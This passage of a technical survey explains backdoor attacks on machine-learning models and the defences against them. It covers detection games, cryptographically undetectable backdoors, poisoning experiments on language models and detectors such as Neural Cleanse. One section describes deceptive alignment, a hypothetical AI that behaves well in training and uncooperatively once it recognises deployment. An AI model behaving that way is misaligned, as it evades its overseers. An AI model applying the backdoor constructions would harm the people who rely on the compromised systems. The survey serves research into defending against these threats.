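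The order of moves in the game rules this out. If the attacker must commit to the original function before x\* is chosen, its password will almost certainly not be x\*, so it will answer 0 there. The backdoored function must then answer 1 on x\*, which makes x\* its password. The defender can therefore reject any input that matches the password, and will rarely reject an ordinary input, which matches with probability only 1 in 2ⁿ.

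### VC dimension and the voting defence

How small ε has to be depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of points if every way of labelling those points with 0s and 1s is produced by some function in the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

The cut-off models have a VC dimension of 1. They can approve or refuse any single score, but given two scores they can't approve the lower and refuse the higher. If the bank could instead approve any interval of scores, the dimension would be 2, because an interval can include both, either or neither of two scores, but can't include two scores and leave out one between them. The password functions also have a dimension of 1. ARC notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters.

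Christiano and colleagues' main theorem gives the best chance of winning that a defender with unlimited computing time can guarantee. For a class of VC dimension d, it is 1 minus a constant times dε, or 1/2 if that is larger. No method can guarantee a chance above 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, and theirs achieves at least 1 − 15dε. Near-certain detection is therefore possible exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d.

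The defender can't do better because the attacker can use d points that the class shatters. The attacker gives d − 1 of them probability ε each and the last point the remaining probability, then labels the d − 1 points at random. If one of these points comes up as the trigger, the attacker flips only its label. The new labelling is also random and has the same distribution as the original, so the defender can only guess. With 1,001 points and ε = 0.001, the trigger is always one of the randomly labelled points, so the defender has to guess in every game.

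The defender's method is a vote among predictions:

1. Draw a sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs from D and label them with the suspect function.
2. Use only this sample to predict the answer on the input in question. For a sample of m − 1 inputs, a method from Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth is wrong on at most a fraction d/m of random inputs.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh samples.
4. Reject if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's actual answer.

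The samples are kept small so that each has at most a one-in-five chance of including any input on which the original and backdoored functions disagree. Most samples are therefore unaffected by the backdoor, and the majority vote recovers the original function's output. Larger samples would make each prediction more accurate on a clean function, but they would also be more likely to include an input on which the two functions disagree.

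For example, if d is 10 and ε is 0.0001, each sample has 2,000 inputs. The vote is wrong at most about 1% of the time for an original function and 2% for a backdoored one, plus an amount that shrinks towards zero as the number of votes grows. The defender wins about 98.5% of games.

The second step of the proof works only if the trigger x\* is drawn at random from D, because the predictor's error rate is an average over inputs drawn from D. An attacker who could choose x\* freely could pick one of the few inputs that the predictor gets wrong, such as a score right beside the cut-off.

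Christiano and colleagues adapted the vote from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022), which concerns attackers who corrupt training data to change the answer on a particular input. The full version of their paper, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), also describes a defence that doesn't involve learning. The defender draws a random function from the class, strongly favouring functions that agree with the suspect one on most inputs, and compares the two answers on the input in question. The draw must range widely enough that it hardly matters whether it starts from the original or the backdoored function, but not so widely that the drawn function is no longer accurate. The best compromise gives the same guarantee as voting, up to a logarithmic factor.

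For large models, the theorem guarantees very little. If a language model with 7 billion parameters has a VC dimension of about 7 billion, then 1 − 15dε exceeds 1/2 only when ε is below about 1 in 210 billion. A trigger like the word "pls", which Hughes and colleagues used in *ToxScreen*, is almost certainly far more common than that in ordinary prompts. But ARC points out that bounds based on VC dimension are notoriously weak for neural networks. These networks learn from far less data than the bounds suggest, and a defence based on learning would benefit from that too.

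### When the defender's computing time is limited

The voting defence takes exponential time because the Haussler–Littlestone–Warmuth predictor does. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if some method's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length (polynomial time) and the method works whenever ε is below some similarly modest limit.

Any class that is efficiently learnable in the probably approximately correct (PAC) sense is also efficiently defendable. A PAC learner takes random labelled examples and, with high probability, produces a function that is right on nearly all inputs. Replacing the slow predictor with an efficient PAC learner makes the vote fast.

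A defender can win even when the functions can't be learned efficiently. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of 2ⁿ random functions that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from examples. Any two of these functions almost certainly disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a second function close enough to the first, and the defender wins by accepting everything. The researchers admit that this example is contrived.

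Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time, branches on its value, and outputs the label at the leaf it reaches. If inputs are uniformly random, the defence is to run the suspect tree once on the suspect input and reject the input if the leaf is too deep. Only a fraction 1/2ᵏ of inputs follow a given path that checks k different bits, so a random input rarely reaches any particular deep leaf.

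A backdoor usually puts a randomly chosen trigger in a deep leaf of the backdoored tree. Suppose the trigger's path fixes k bits in the original tree and j bits in the backdoored one. Together the two paths fix at most k + j bits, so at least a fraction 1/2ᵏ⁺ʲ of all inputs follow both. The trees disagree on all of these inputs, and they can disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall, so at least one of the paths must be long. A random trigger is unlikely to have a long path in the original tree, because that tree has a limited number of leaves and few inputs reach the deep ones. If it doesn't have one there, the long path must be in the backdoored tree, where the defender can see it.

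With 1,000 leaves and a target error of 1%, the defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 17 or more, and the guarantee holds for ε below 1 in 10 billion. The test takes about as long as running the tree once. Learning the tree would require many examples, and Christiano and colleagues know of no algorithm that efficiently learns all such trees from random examples alone. This defence also relies on the trigger being random. An attacker who could choose both the original tree and the trigger could start with a tree in which the trigger reaches a deep leaf, then prune that branch so that the trigger reaches a shallow leaf instead.

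Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic, because it relies on how the function computes its answer. Such defences can be hard to design. For example, watching for unusual combinations of inputs at a logical formula's AND and OR gates can fail to protect it. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that differs from the original on just one input, even though every gate receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether formulas are efficiently defendable.

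No efficient defence exists for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which ARC describes as essentially as expressive as neural networks, if two standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exists, a way of rewriting a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it started from.

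The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key, and obfuscates it. After learning the trigger x\*, the attacker makes a "punctured" key that works on every input except x\* and reveals nothing about the correct output there. The attacker then writes a program that uses this key and has the wrong output for x\* built in, and obfuscates that program too.

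If the attacker had built in the right answer, the new program would have behaved exactly like the original, and obfuscation would have hidden the difference in their code. Since the punctured key reveals nothing about the right answer on x\*, a defender can't tell that the built-in answer is wrong. A polynomial-time defender therefore does barely better than chance, even though the trigger is random and the two functions differ on only one input in 2ⁿ. Computation is the only obstacle, since the voting defence would easily beat this attacker if it had exponential time.

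### Training in the role of the attacker

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training because it recognises that it is in training, and behaves uncooperatively when there are signs that it is not. In the analogy, a reliably cooperative model is the original function and a deceptive one is the backdoored function. The trigger is any input that indicates to the model that training is over. The training process plays the role of the attacker, since no person plants the backdoor.

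ARC says this approach is difficult because "an unconstrained adversary will always win", while any particular constraint may be unrealistic. The cut-off example shows that the first claim is too strong for some simple classes, but nobody would expect a large neural network to be so simple. The second problem is harder to avoid.

If a deceptive model often behaved differently from a cooperative one during training, further training would correct it. ARC therefore thinks it reasonable to assume that ε is small compared with 1/d, provided the amount of training data grows in line with the number of parameters. Under this assumption, the main theorem would make detection possible in principle.

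But ARC doubts that the voting defence would work here, because the trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning about its situation rather than being random. Training new models on the suspect model's answers could also recreate the deception, since a similar process produced it. Other ways of finding a more "normal" version of the model have the same weakness if deception is a natural result of training. Christiano and colleagues find mechanistic defences more promising, because a defender might spot the part of the model that computes whether it is in training, but they concede that few such defences exist.

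The result on circuits applies only loosely to trained networks. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographically obfuscated program, but researchers already struggle to understand how trained networks work. Unlike the defender in the game, the developer of a deceptive model has access to the whole training process. The attacker's construction depends on a secret key, and a defender with the key could detect the trigger. In the short talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) concluded that researchers should examine the training data and watch the model during training to see when a backdoor appears. ARC suggests building this into the game by giving the defender a record of the attacker's computation.

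### When a random trigger is a fair assumption

A random trigger is a fair assumption when the attacker cannot choose the input. Suppose someone briefly gains access to a bank's finished model and wants it to approve a particular customer. The honest model and the customer's details already exist. If the customer is fairly typical, the application is much like a random draw from the bank's usual applications. The attacker must then change the model's answer on an input they did not choose while leaving nearly all its other answers unchanged, as the game requires.

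For most of the attacks described so far, it is not fair to assume that the trigger is drawn from D, the distribution that determines ε. In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues chose the yellow sticker themselves, and ordinary photographs of road signs almost never include one. Choosing a sticker or a password at random wouldn't help, because the trigger still wouldn't be drawn from D. A defender could still try the vote. Networks trained on ordinary photographs might well classify a stickered stop sign as a stop sign and so expose the backdoor, but that would depend on how they generalise, and the theorem would not guarantee it.

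The assumption that an honest model exists before the trigger is chosen can also fail. A dishonest firm that trains a model from scratch has no earlier honest model. A defender can imagine the model an honest firm would have delivered, but the dishonest firm may have chosen the task, data or architecture with the trigger already in mind.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, let the attacker pick the input and make assumptions about the data instead. Their example is a tax authority that buys a fraud detector from a dishonest company. The company sells tax evaders tiny edits, such as writing "E 64th St." for "East 64th Street", that make the detector pass their filings. These inputs are not random. The defender only has to produce an answer that the attacker can't control, and no longer has to detect anything.

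One of their methods applies when the correct answer is close to a linear function of n measurements and the inputs are spread evenly over a convex region. The defender runs the model on two random points that lie on a straight line with the suspicious input, but never on that input itself. The points are chosen so that each, taken alone, is evenly distributed over the region. A model that is accurate on most inputs will probably be accurate on both points, so the defender can estimate the correct answer for the suspicious input by extending the line through the two outputs. They repeat this several times and take the median. The number of queries does not grow with n, but the errors do. To get within δ of the correct answer, the defender needs a model whose outputs are usually within δ/(20n) of correct.

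Querying the model at points near the suspicious input, as the common defence randomised smoothing does, would not work because an attacker can plant the backdoor in the whole neighbourhood of the target (MIT lecture notes, 2026). The linear method avoids this problem because it queries points spread over the entire region, and an attacker who corrupted enough of them to defeat it would noticeably reduce the model's accuracy.

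Goldwasser and colleagues have similar results for polynomials and for some functions of bits, including shallow decision trees. They also prove that the defence must assume something about the data if it is to use fewer resources than training a new model. For instance, if the correct answers follow no pattern, knowing the answers for some inputs doesn't help predict the others. Their defence is therefore attractive for simple prediction tasks, but it is hard to see what the equivalent assumption would be for a language model.

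### Changing what the defender has

The LessWrong post *Safe Distillation with a Powerful Untrusted AI* keeps the random trigger but lets the defender question a trusted source of answers before using the model. The defender is a human who wants a copy of that source that takes less computation to run, and a powerful AI that may be malicious supplies one. The human has only polynomial time, while the AI has unlimited computing power. The post proves that the human can defend polynomial-size circuits, the class for which Christiano and colleagues showed that an unaided defender fails.

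The human first collects the trusted source's answers to n³ random questions. Many circuits may fit these answers. For each later input, the AI must prove that more than 99% of the fitting circuits agree with the copy's answer. It does so through an interactive proof, which lets a weak checker verify claims from a much stronger prover. If the AI can't prove this, the human flags the input. Asking the AI for just one fitting circuit would be unsafe, because it could offer one that is wrong on exactly the trigger. But nearly all the fitting circuits are right on a randomly chosen trigger. The scheme is far from practical, since the AI must do extremely hard computations and supply a proof for every input. The post lists a trigger chosen by the AI as an unsolved problem.

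Restricting the attacker to poisoned data also changes the result for circuits. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who choose a rule for which inputs count as triggers, but can convey it to the model only through the labels of training examples. The training process has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same process and learn it too. The attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn this way.

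Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models distinguished triggers from other inputs with an accuracy of 86% to 94%, and the defenders' reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Both accuracies stayed at around 50%, no better than guessing.

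Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. The defender in these experiments starts with thousands of examples correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which is a strong assumption. To test the defender without these labels, Kaneko planted triggers of up to ten strings that all had to appear together, and used an existing search method, Piccolo, to find likely triggers from the backdoored model itself. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels, and with three to eight strings it needed about three times as many. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

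## Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

In Christiano and colleagues' result on circuits, the attacker hides the backdoor inside an obfuscated program, which a trained network would not normally resemble. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a backdoored model can pass for the product of an ordinary training algorithm, provided certain computational problems are hard. The result covers every kind of model if the detector can only query the model, but just two simple kinds of network if it can read the weights.

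### What "undetectable" means

In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. Like the company that sold edits to tax evaders, the firm tells paying applicants which small details to change so that the model approves their loans. A backdoor in this sense consists of two algorithms. One trains a model and produces a secret key. The other uses the key to turn almost any input into a very similar one that the model classifies the opposite way. The trigger can therefore differ between inputs, unlike a sticker or a fixed phrase.

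The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the firm's models from those of an honest training algorithm. A test is efficient if it runs in time polynomial in n, the security parameter, which governs the length of the key. If a test flags an honestly trained model with probability p₀ and a backdoored one with probability p₁, the gap between p₀ and p₁ must be negligible for every efficient test, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n. The test's average error is ½ − ½(p₁ − p₀), so as n grows, every efficient test does at most negligibly better than a coin toss.

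If the definition allowed all tests, however slow, the largest gap would be the total variation distance. Two distributions can be far apart by that measure even when no efficient test can tell them apart.

Knowing exactly how the attacker works, apart from the key, does not help an efficient detector find the backdoor, so an adversary-aware detector does no better than a universal one. The key resembles the secret list in Pichler and colleagues' proof, except that a detector with unlimited time could try every possible key.

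### Detectors that only query the model

The first theorem is that, if one-way functions exist, every training algorithm has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient detector can recognise from queries alone. The proof uses digital signatures. Only someone with a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The backdoored model differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature. To notice a difference, a detector would have to submit such an input, which would require forging a signature, and that is infeasible. The argument holds even if the detector can also query the original model.

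A defender who also has the weights may well notice the signature check, but they still can't find an input that sets it off, so trigger inversion fails. Input-level detection becomes easy, however, because the defender can take the public key from the model and check each input for a valid signature.

Fine-tuning does not reliably remove this backdoor. Most natural versions of it survive further training, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network, making it only modestly larger, so that gradient descent leaves it completely unchanged. A defender who tried to fine-tune the rewritten network would see that it had not changed, so the alteration would be fairly easy to notice.

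### Detectors that read the weights

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that undetectability is harder to achieve against a detector that has the weights, because such a detector can also run any query. The main theorem for this setting concerns random Fourier features, a method that draws the hidden weights of a one-hidden-layer network at random from a normal distribution and trains only the output layer. The attacker follows this algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The detector sees the architecture, the weights and the training data.

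The proof is a reduction, which shows that an efficient detector would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard:

1. Someone receives a batch of random vectors and has to decide whether they are ordinary normal draws or contain a faint pattern along a secret direction. This is a form of a problem called continuous learning with errors.
2. They can turn the batch into a trained network, which is honest in the first case and backdoored in the second.
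3. The detector's verdict on the network then answers the question about the batch.
4. Earlier work had shown that anyone who could answer such questions efficiently could also solve certain lattice problems efficiently with a quantum computer.

A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. One of the problems, GapSVP, is to estimate the length of the shortest step between two grid points. The other, SIVP, is to find a full set of short steps in independent directions. The theorem assumes that at least one of these problems is too hard for any polynomial-time quantum algorithm.

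A second theorem covers one-layer networks with random weights and ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. It relies on the planted clique problem, which is to find a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

These guarantees hold only as the models grow, so they may not ensure that a backdoor is hard to detect in a network of a given size. The attacker can limit the trigger to d^(1/c) of the model's d inputs, for any constant c, but the proof then relies on the hardness of a lattice problem with only that many dimensions. With a million inputs and c = 4, the trigger changes about 32 of them, and an ordinary computer can easily solve lattice problems in 32 dimensions.

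Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, raise a more damaging objection to the random Fourier features result. Anyone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work at least as well as the attacker's, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no advantage.

### What the theorems assume and leave open

The attacker must control the training run or the finished model, keep a key secret and be able to alter inputs once the model is in use. They don't need to know anything about the detector, since the theorems cover every detector that runs in polynomial time without the key.

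In the theorems about weights, the attacker needs to control the random numbers, so a customer could defend against these backdoors by supplying the numbers and demanding a cryptographic proof that the firm used them in the agreed algorithm. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that such proofs take a lot of computation. They also work better when the firm only rents out computing power than when the customer is paying for its expertise.

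The theorems about weights do not cover most networks in use. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the main obstacle is that the proofs compare the model with a known random distribution of weights, and nobody can write down such a distribution for a pre-trained network. Ordinary training also goes on to adjust the hidden weights, and whether these backdoors can survive that is an open question.

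The theorems also don't cover an attacker who can only poison data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suspect that poisoning would usually leave traces that existing statistical defences can find. Kaneko's work partly explains why poisoning may not be enough. The models failed to learn a trigger rule whose recovery is closely related to learning with errors, so the hardness that would have kept a defender from finding the rule also kept the models from learning it. Hiding a key in the model doesn't avoid this problem if the key can get there only through the labels. However, a poisoner might still be able to conceal that a backdoor exists, and Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using a secret key.

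### Stronger results since 2022

Researchers have tried to extend the results about weights to more realistic models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension to neural networks and language models that uses indistinguishability obfuscation. It is impractical, and it requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* applies sparse principal component analysis, the problem behind the ReLU theorem, to pre-trained image classifiers with many layers.

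Bogdanov and colleagues hide a backdoor even from detectors with unlimited computing time. Their networks can be deep, but the first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input into fewer numbers. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Whoever holds the backdoor key can alter any input while barely changing the output, which could cause missed detections or false alarms in a sensitive system.

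The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. If the first layer compresses n = 1,000,000 numbers into m = 100, this is 0.01, and even the best possible detector is wrong at least 49.5% of the time. If it compresses only tenfold, the distance could be as high as 0.32, and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to 34%. The result is much stronger for networks that compress their inputs heavily.

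Detection fails here because honest networks of this kind almost always contain the same weakness: pairs of inputs whose outputs nearly coincide. Finding such a pair in a given network would require solving lattice problems that are believed to be hard. The attacker avoids this by generating the network together with one such pair, so a backdoored network differs from an honest one mainly in that someone knows its weakness. If the lattice problems turned out to be easy, the backdoor would be just as hard to detect, but anyone could exploit honest networks in the same way.

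### Whether the hardness assumptions still hold

| Result | Models | Detector | Hardness assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Any | Efficient, queries only | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Random Fourier features | Efficient, reads weights | GapSVP or SIVP is hard for quantum computers |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | One-layer random ReLU networks | Efficient, reads weights | Planted clique is hard |
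| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed, random first layer | Unlimited time, reads weights | None for hiding the backdoor; lattice problems for keeping others from exploiting the weakness |

Two results from late 2026 are relevant to these assumptions. The first refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis but leaves the assumptions intact. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with n yes-or-no variables, takes time exponential in n. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. The theorems about backdoors assume only that certain problems have no polynomial-time solution, and an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still far slower than polynomial. Planted clique, for example, has long had an algorithm that takes time n^O(log n), much faster than the new one for 3-SAT.

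*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note that ChatGPT wrote under Smart's direction, applies the new technique to a relative of the problem behind the random Fourier features theorem. The attack takes time 2^O(N/√log N) for an encoded problem of size N, so the exponent shrinks only slightly. Even this saving requires very small random noise in the problem, and Smart does not present the attack as practical.

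The second result is a quantum algorithm that Anthropic announced in November 2026. It solves some problems on module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure, in quasi-polynomial time, only a little slower than polynomial. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, notes that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and that some of its other findings strengthen the case for them. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. The theorem on random Fourier features assumes that the problems are hard for lattices in general, and a fast algorithm for one special family does not refute that assumption.

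Yilei Chen's *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (2024) announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for GapSVP, but two researchers independently found a critical mistake in it eight days later, according to Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024). All of these assumptions remain unproven, and the guarantees in the theorems about backdoors hold only if the assumptions they rely on are true.

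### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest randomised smoothing, which averages the model's outputs over points near the input. But the defender must assume a limit on the size of the trigger, and an attacker who learns the limit can exceed it.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, who devised the method of extending a line through two outputs, make assumptions about the task instead. They compare their approach to hand-washing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

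Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers which wrap around, like the hours on a clock, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers, which cancels u. If errors in the three calls are independent, all three are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. The user repeats this with new values of u and takes the majority answer. After 101 rounds, which take 303 calls instead of one, the majority is wrong about 1% of the time. The user still doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

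An attacker could defeat this version by corrupting every sum that starts with one particular x. Those sums are a tiny share of all inputs, but the first call would always fail for that x. The linear method avoids this because each of its two points is drawn uniformly from all possible inputs.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues count a backdoor as removed if the final answers are essentially the same whichever model the attacker supplied. The supplied model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with labelled examples. The task must have a suitable structure, which the defender usually has to assume. Their method is adversary-unaware because they assume nothing about the trigger, the target behaviour or how the attacker planted the backdoor. The guarantees don't depend on any unproven hardness assumption.

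This defence works only if the supplied model is extremely accurate. Suppose house prices are a linear function of 100 measurements, and the defender wants answers within $20,000 of the correct price. The basic linear method then needs a model that is usually within $10, and the attacker can still choose where in that range the answer falls. Running the method takes no labelled examples, whereas learning the function from scratch would take a number proportional to the number of measurements. An improved version stops the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down, but it tolerates only slightly larger errors in the supplied model. It also needs labelled examples and assumes that the noise in the true prices is harmless.

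The requirement is even stricter for yes-or-no questions about n bits that a decision tree of depth log n can answer. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender can build an entire clean model in polynomial time. The standard way of learning one from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps, or 10³⁰ for n = 1,000. But the guarantee applies only if the supplied model is wrong on at most one input in 36 million, and the defender would need tens of millions of labelled examples to check that.

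## Detectors that assume a form of attack without saying so

Spectral signatures, activation clustering, Neural Cleanse and STRIP, four detectors from 2018 and 2019, remain standard reference points for work on backdoored classifiers. None takes a description of the attacker as input, and all four did very well in their designers' own tests. But if Pichler and colleagues are right that a working detector must be adversary-aware, at least implicitly, each must contain a model of the attacker. This model is usually in the quantity the method measures, such as the size of a patch or the distance between two groups of images.

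The designers did state some of their assumptions. All four papers describe an attacker, and the STRIP paper states that the method covers only triggers that work on any input. The designers left other assumptions unstated, treating them as common sense about what a backdoor looks like.

### Neural Cleanse and the smallest patch

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is a model-level detector for a defender who has the trained network and some correctly labelled clean images. The method is based on the observation that a trigger is a shortcut. If a sticker makes the network classify any road sign as a speed limit, then a small change is enough to move every image into the speed-limit class, while moving every image into a class that nobody has targeted should take a much larger change. The method therefore uses trigger inversion to estimate, for each class, the smallest change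 that moves every image into it.

A candidate change has two parts. The pattern Δ is a full-size image of replacement colours. The mask m gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the pattern replaces the original. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ,

calculated pixel by pixel. For each class t, the method looks for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over the clean images. Here f(x′) is the network's prediction, ℓ measures how far that prediction is from t, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values. The second term is a penalty on large masks, and λ sets its weight. The method adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images end up in class t.

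The result is one mask size per class, and the last step is to look for a class whose mask is unusually small. Suppose a classifier has ten classes and the search produces these (invented) sizes:

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 66 | 72 | 58 | 80 | 70 | 14 | 76 | 54 | 74 | 62 |
| Distance from the median | 2 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 54 | 8 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
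| Anomaly index | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The median mask size is 68. The median of the ten distances from 68, called the median absolute deviation, is 7. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data, which gives 10.4. Each class's anomaly index is its distance divided by 10.4. Neural Cleanse flags any class with an index above 2 and a mask smaller than the median, so it flags only class 5.

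Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognised digits, road signs or faces. Four had white-square triggers covering roughly 1% of the image, and the other two had triggers covering 7%. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while their clean counterparts were below 2. The search often recovered something close to the real trigger. In the digit classifier, the attacker's square had 16 pixels, and the recovered mask had a size of 12 and was in the same corner. But in one of the face recognisers, the attacker's square covered 3,481 pixels, and the search found a mask of size 311 somewhere else in the image. The method looks for the smallest pattern that sends images to a given class, which may not be the attacker's trigger.

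A handful of clean networks is little evidence about false positives. If clean mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them would fall more than two standard deviations below the mean, and the method would flag about 21% of clean models with ten classes. Real mask sizes need not be normal, and none of the clean networks in the paper crossed the threshold. But in one backdoored face recogniser with 1,283 classes, the method flagged 23 clean classes as well as the backdoored one. Wang and colleagues consider this harmless because retraining the network to ignore all the recovered triggers barely reduced its accuracy. That reasoning suits someone repairing a model better than someone deciding whether to accuse a supplier.

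### What the mask and the outlier score take for granted

The penalty on |m| builds in the assumption that triggers are small. In the invented example, a trigger that needed a mask of 50 would still have the smallest mask of all ten classes, but its index would be only 1.7 and the detector would pass the model. Wang and colleagues found the same thing with real networks. Once a white square covered more than about 19% of a road-sign image, its mask could not be told apart from those of the clean classes. The limit was 18% for digits and 39% for one set of faces. The limit depends on the size of the clean masks, which tend to be larger when there are more classes.

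The outlier score assumes that most classes are clean. Suppose five of the ten classes had triggers, with masks of 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and the others had masks of 70, 72, 74, 76 and 80. The median would fall to 45, halfway between the two groups, and every class would be far from it, so no index would exceed 0.9. In practice the method worked with backdoors in up to 3 of 10 digit classes, 8 of 43 road signs and 24 of 65 faces. When more classes were infected, the search still worked, and every infected class had a smaller mask than every clean one. Only the automatic comparison failed, so someone who looked at the recovered triggers might still have noticed them.

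The search also applies the same m and Δ to images from every other class. It would miss a trigger that only affects stop signs, for example, because no small mask would also move all the other signs to the target class. Wang and colleagues suggest searching separately for each pair of source and target classes, which worked on a digit classifier with a single such backdoor. For 43 road signs, this would take 1,806 searches instead of 43, although they sketch a way to reduce the number.

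The assumption that a trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels is harder to repair. If the attacker's trigger warps the whole picture slightly or is different for every image, no single pair of mask and pattern describes it. Wang, Mei and colleagues report in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that existing inversion methods fail to detect models whose trigger is a change of image style. Zhu, Ning and colleagues report that these methods also miss backdoors that target a few chosen images and have no trigger, since there is nothing to reconstruct.

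### Why an outlier score fails with two classes

Many classifiers have only two classes, such as "healthy" and "diseased", and Neural Cleanse can never flag them because their anomaly index is always the same. The median of the two mask sizes is halfway between them, so both sizes are the same distance from it, and that distance is also the median absolute deviation. Each class's index is therefore 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, whether the masks have sizes of 60 and 70 or 1 and 1,000.

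Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, explain that an outlier test needs enough clean classes to establish what is normal, which a two-class task can't provide if both classes may be targets. The defender could compare the mask sizes with those from clean models trained for the same task, but usually has no such models.

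Their replacement examines each class separately. For every clean image in a class, it finds a very small change that makes the classifier give the other answer, then applies that change to the remaining images of the class and measures the proportion that also flip. The average of these proportions is the expected transferability, or ET. The smallest change for one image tends to be specific to that image in a clean classifier, but in a backdoored one it is often close to the trigger, which works on all the images.

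The detector flags a class as a target if the ET of the images outside it exceeds 1/2. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the images or on the network, because of a simple identity. Pick two images at random from the same class. Let P_both be the probability that each image's change also flips the other one, and P_neither the probability that neither change does. Then

ET = ½ + ½(P_both − P_neither).

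Let A be the event that the first image's change flips the second image, and B the reverse. P(A) + P(B) equals the probability that at least one happens, 1 − P_neither, plus the probability that both happen, P_both. The images are interchangeable, so A and B are equally likely, and each has probability (1 − P_neither + P_both)/2. ET equals this probability, so it is above 1/2 exactly when P_both is greater than P_neither.

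The identity is exact, but the claim that clean classifiers fall below 1/2 is partly empirical. Xiang and colleagues checked 50 pairs of images in each of six clean classifiers. For most pairs, a single change that flipped both images had to be larger than a change that flipped either one alone. They also prove that P_both tends to 0 as the search approaches the true minimum. This theorem applies to backdoored classes too, so a perfect search would also bring the ET of those classes down to 1/2 or less. The method works because practical searches are slightly imprecise and tend to settle on the trigger for many different images. If the trigger is smaller than this imprecision, they prove that ET equals exactly 1.

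Xiang and colleagues tested the method on 145 two-class problems made from six image datasets, with 20 clean images per class. One version searches for a faint change added to the image and the other for a small patch. The first correctly identified the backdoors in 136 of 145 models with faint triggers and raised no false alarms on 145 clean models. The second correctly identified them in 103 of 105 models with patches but raised 14 false alarms on the same clean models. A defender who doesn't know the trigger type has to run both versions, as Xiang and colleagues recommend, and would have wrongly flagged about 10% of the clean models.

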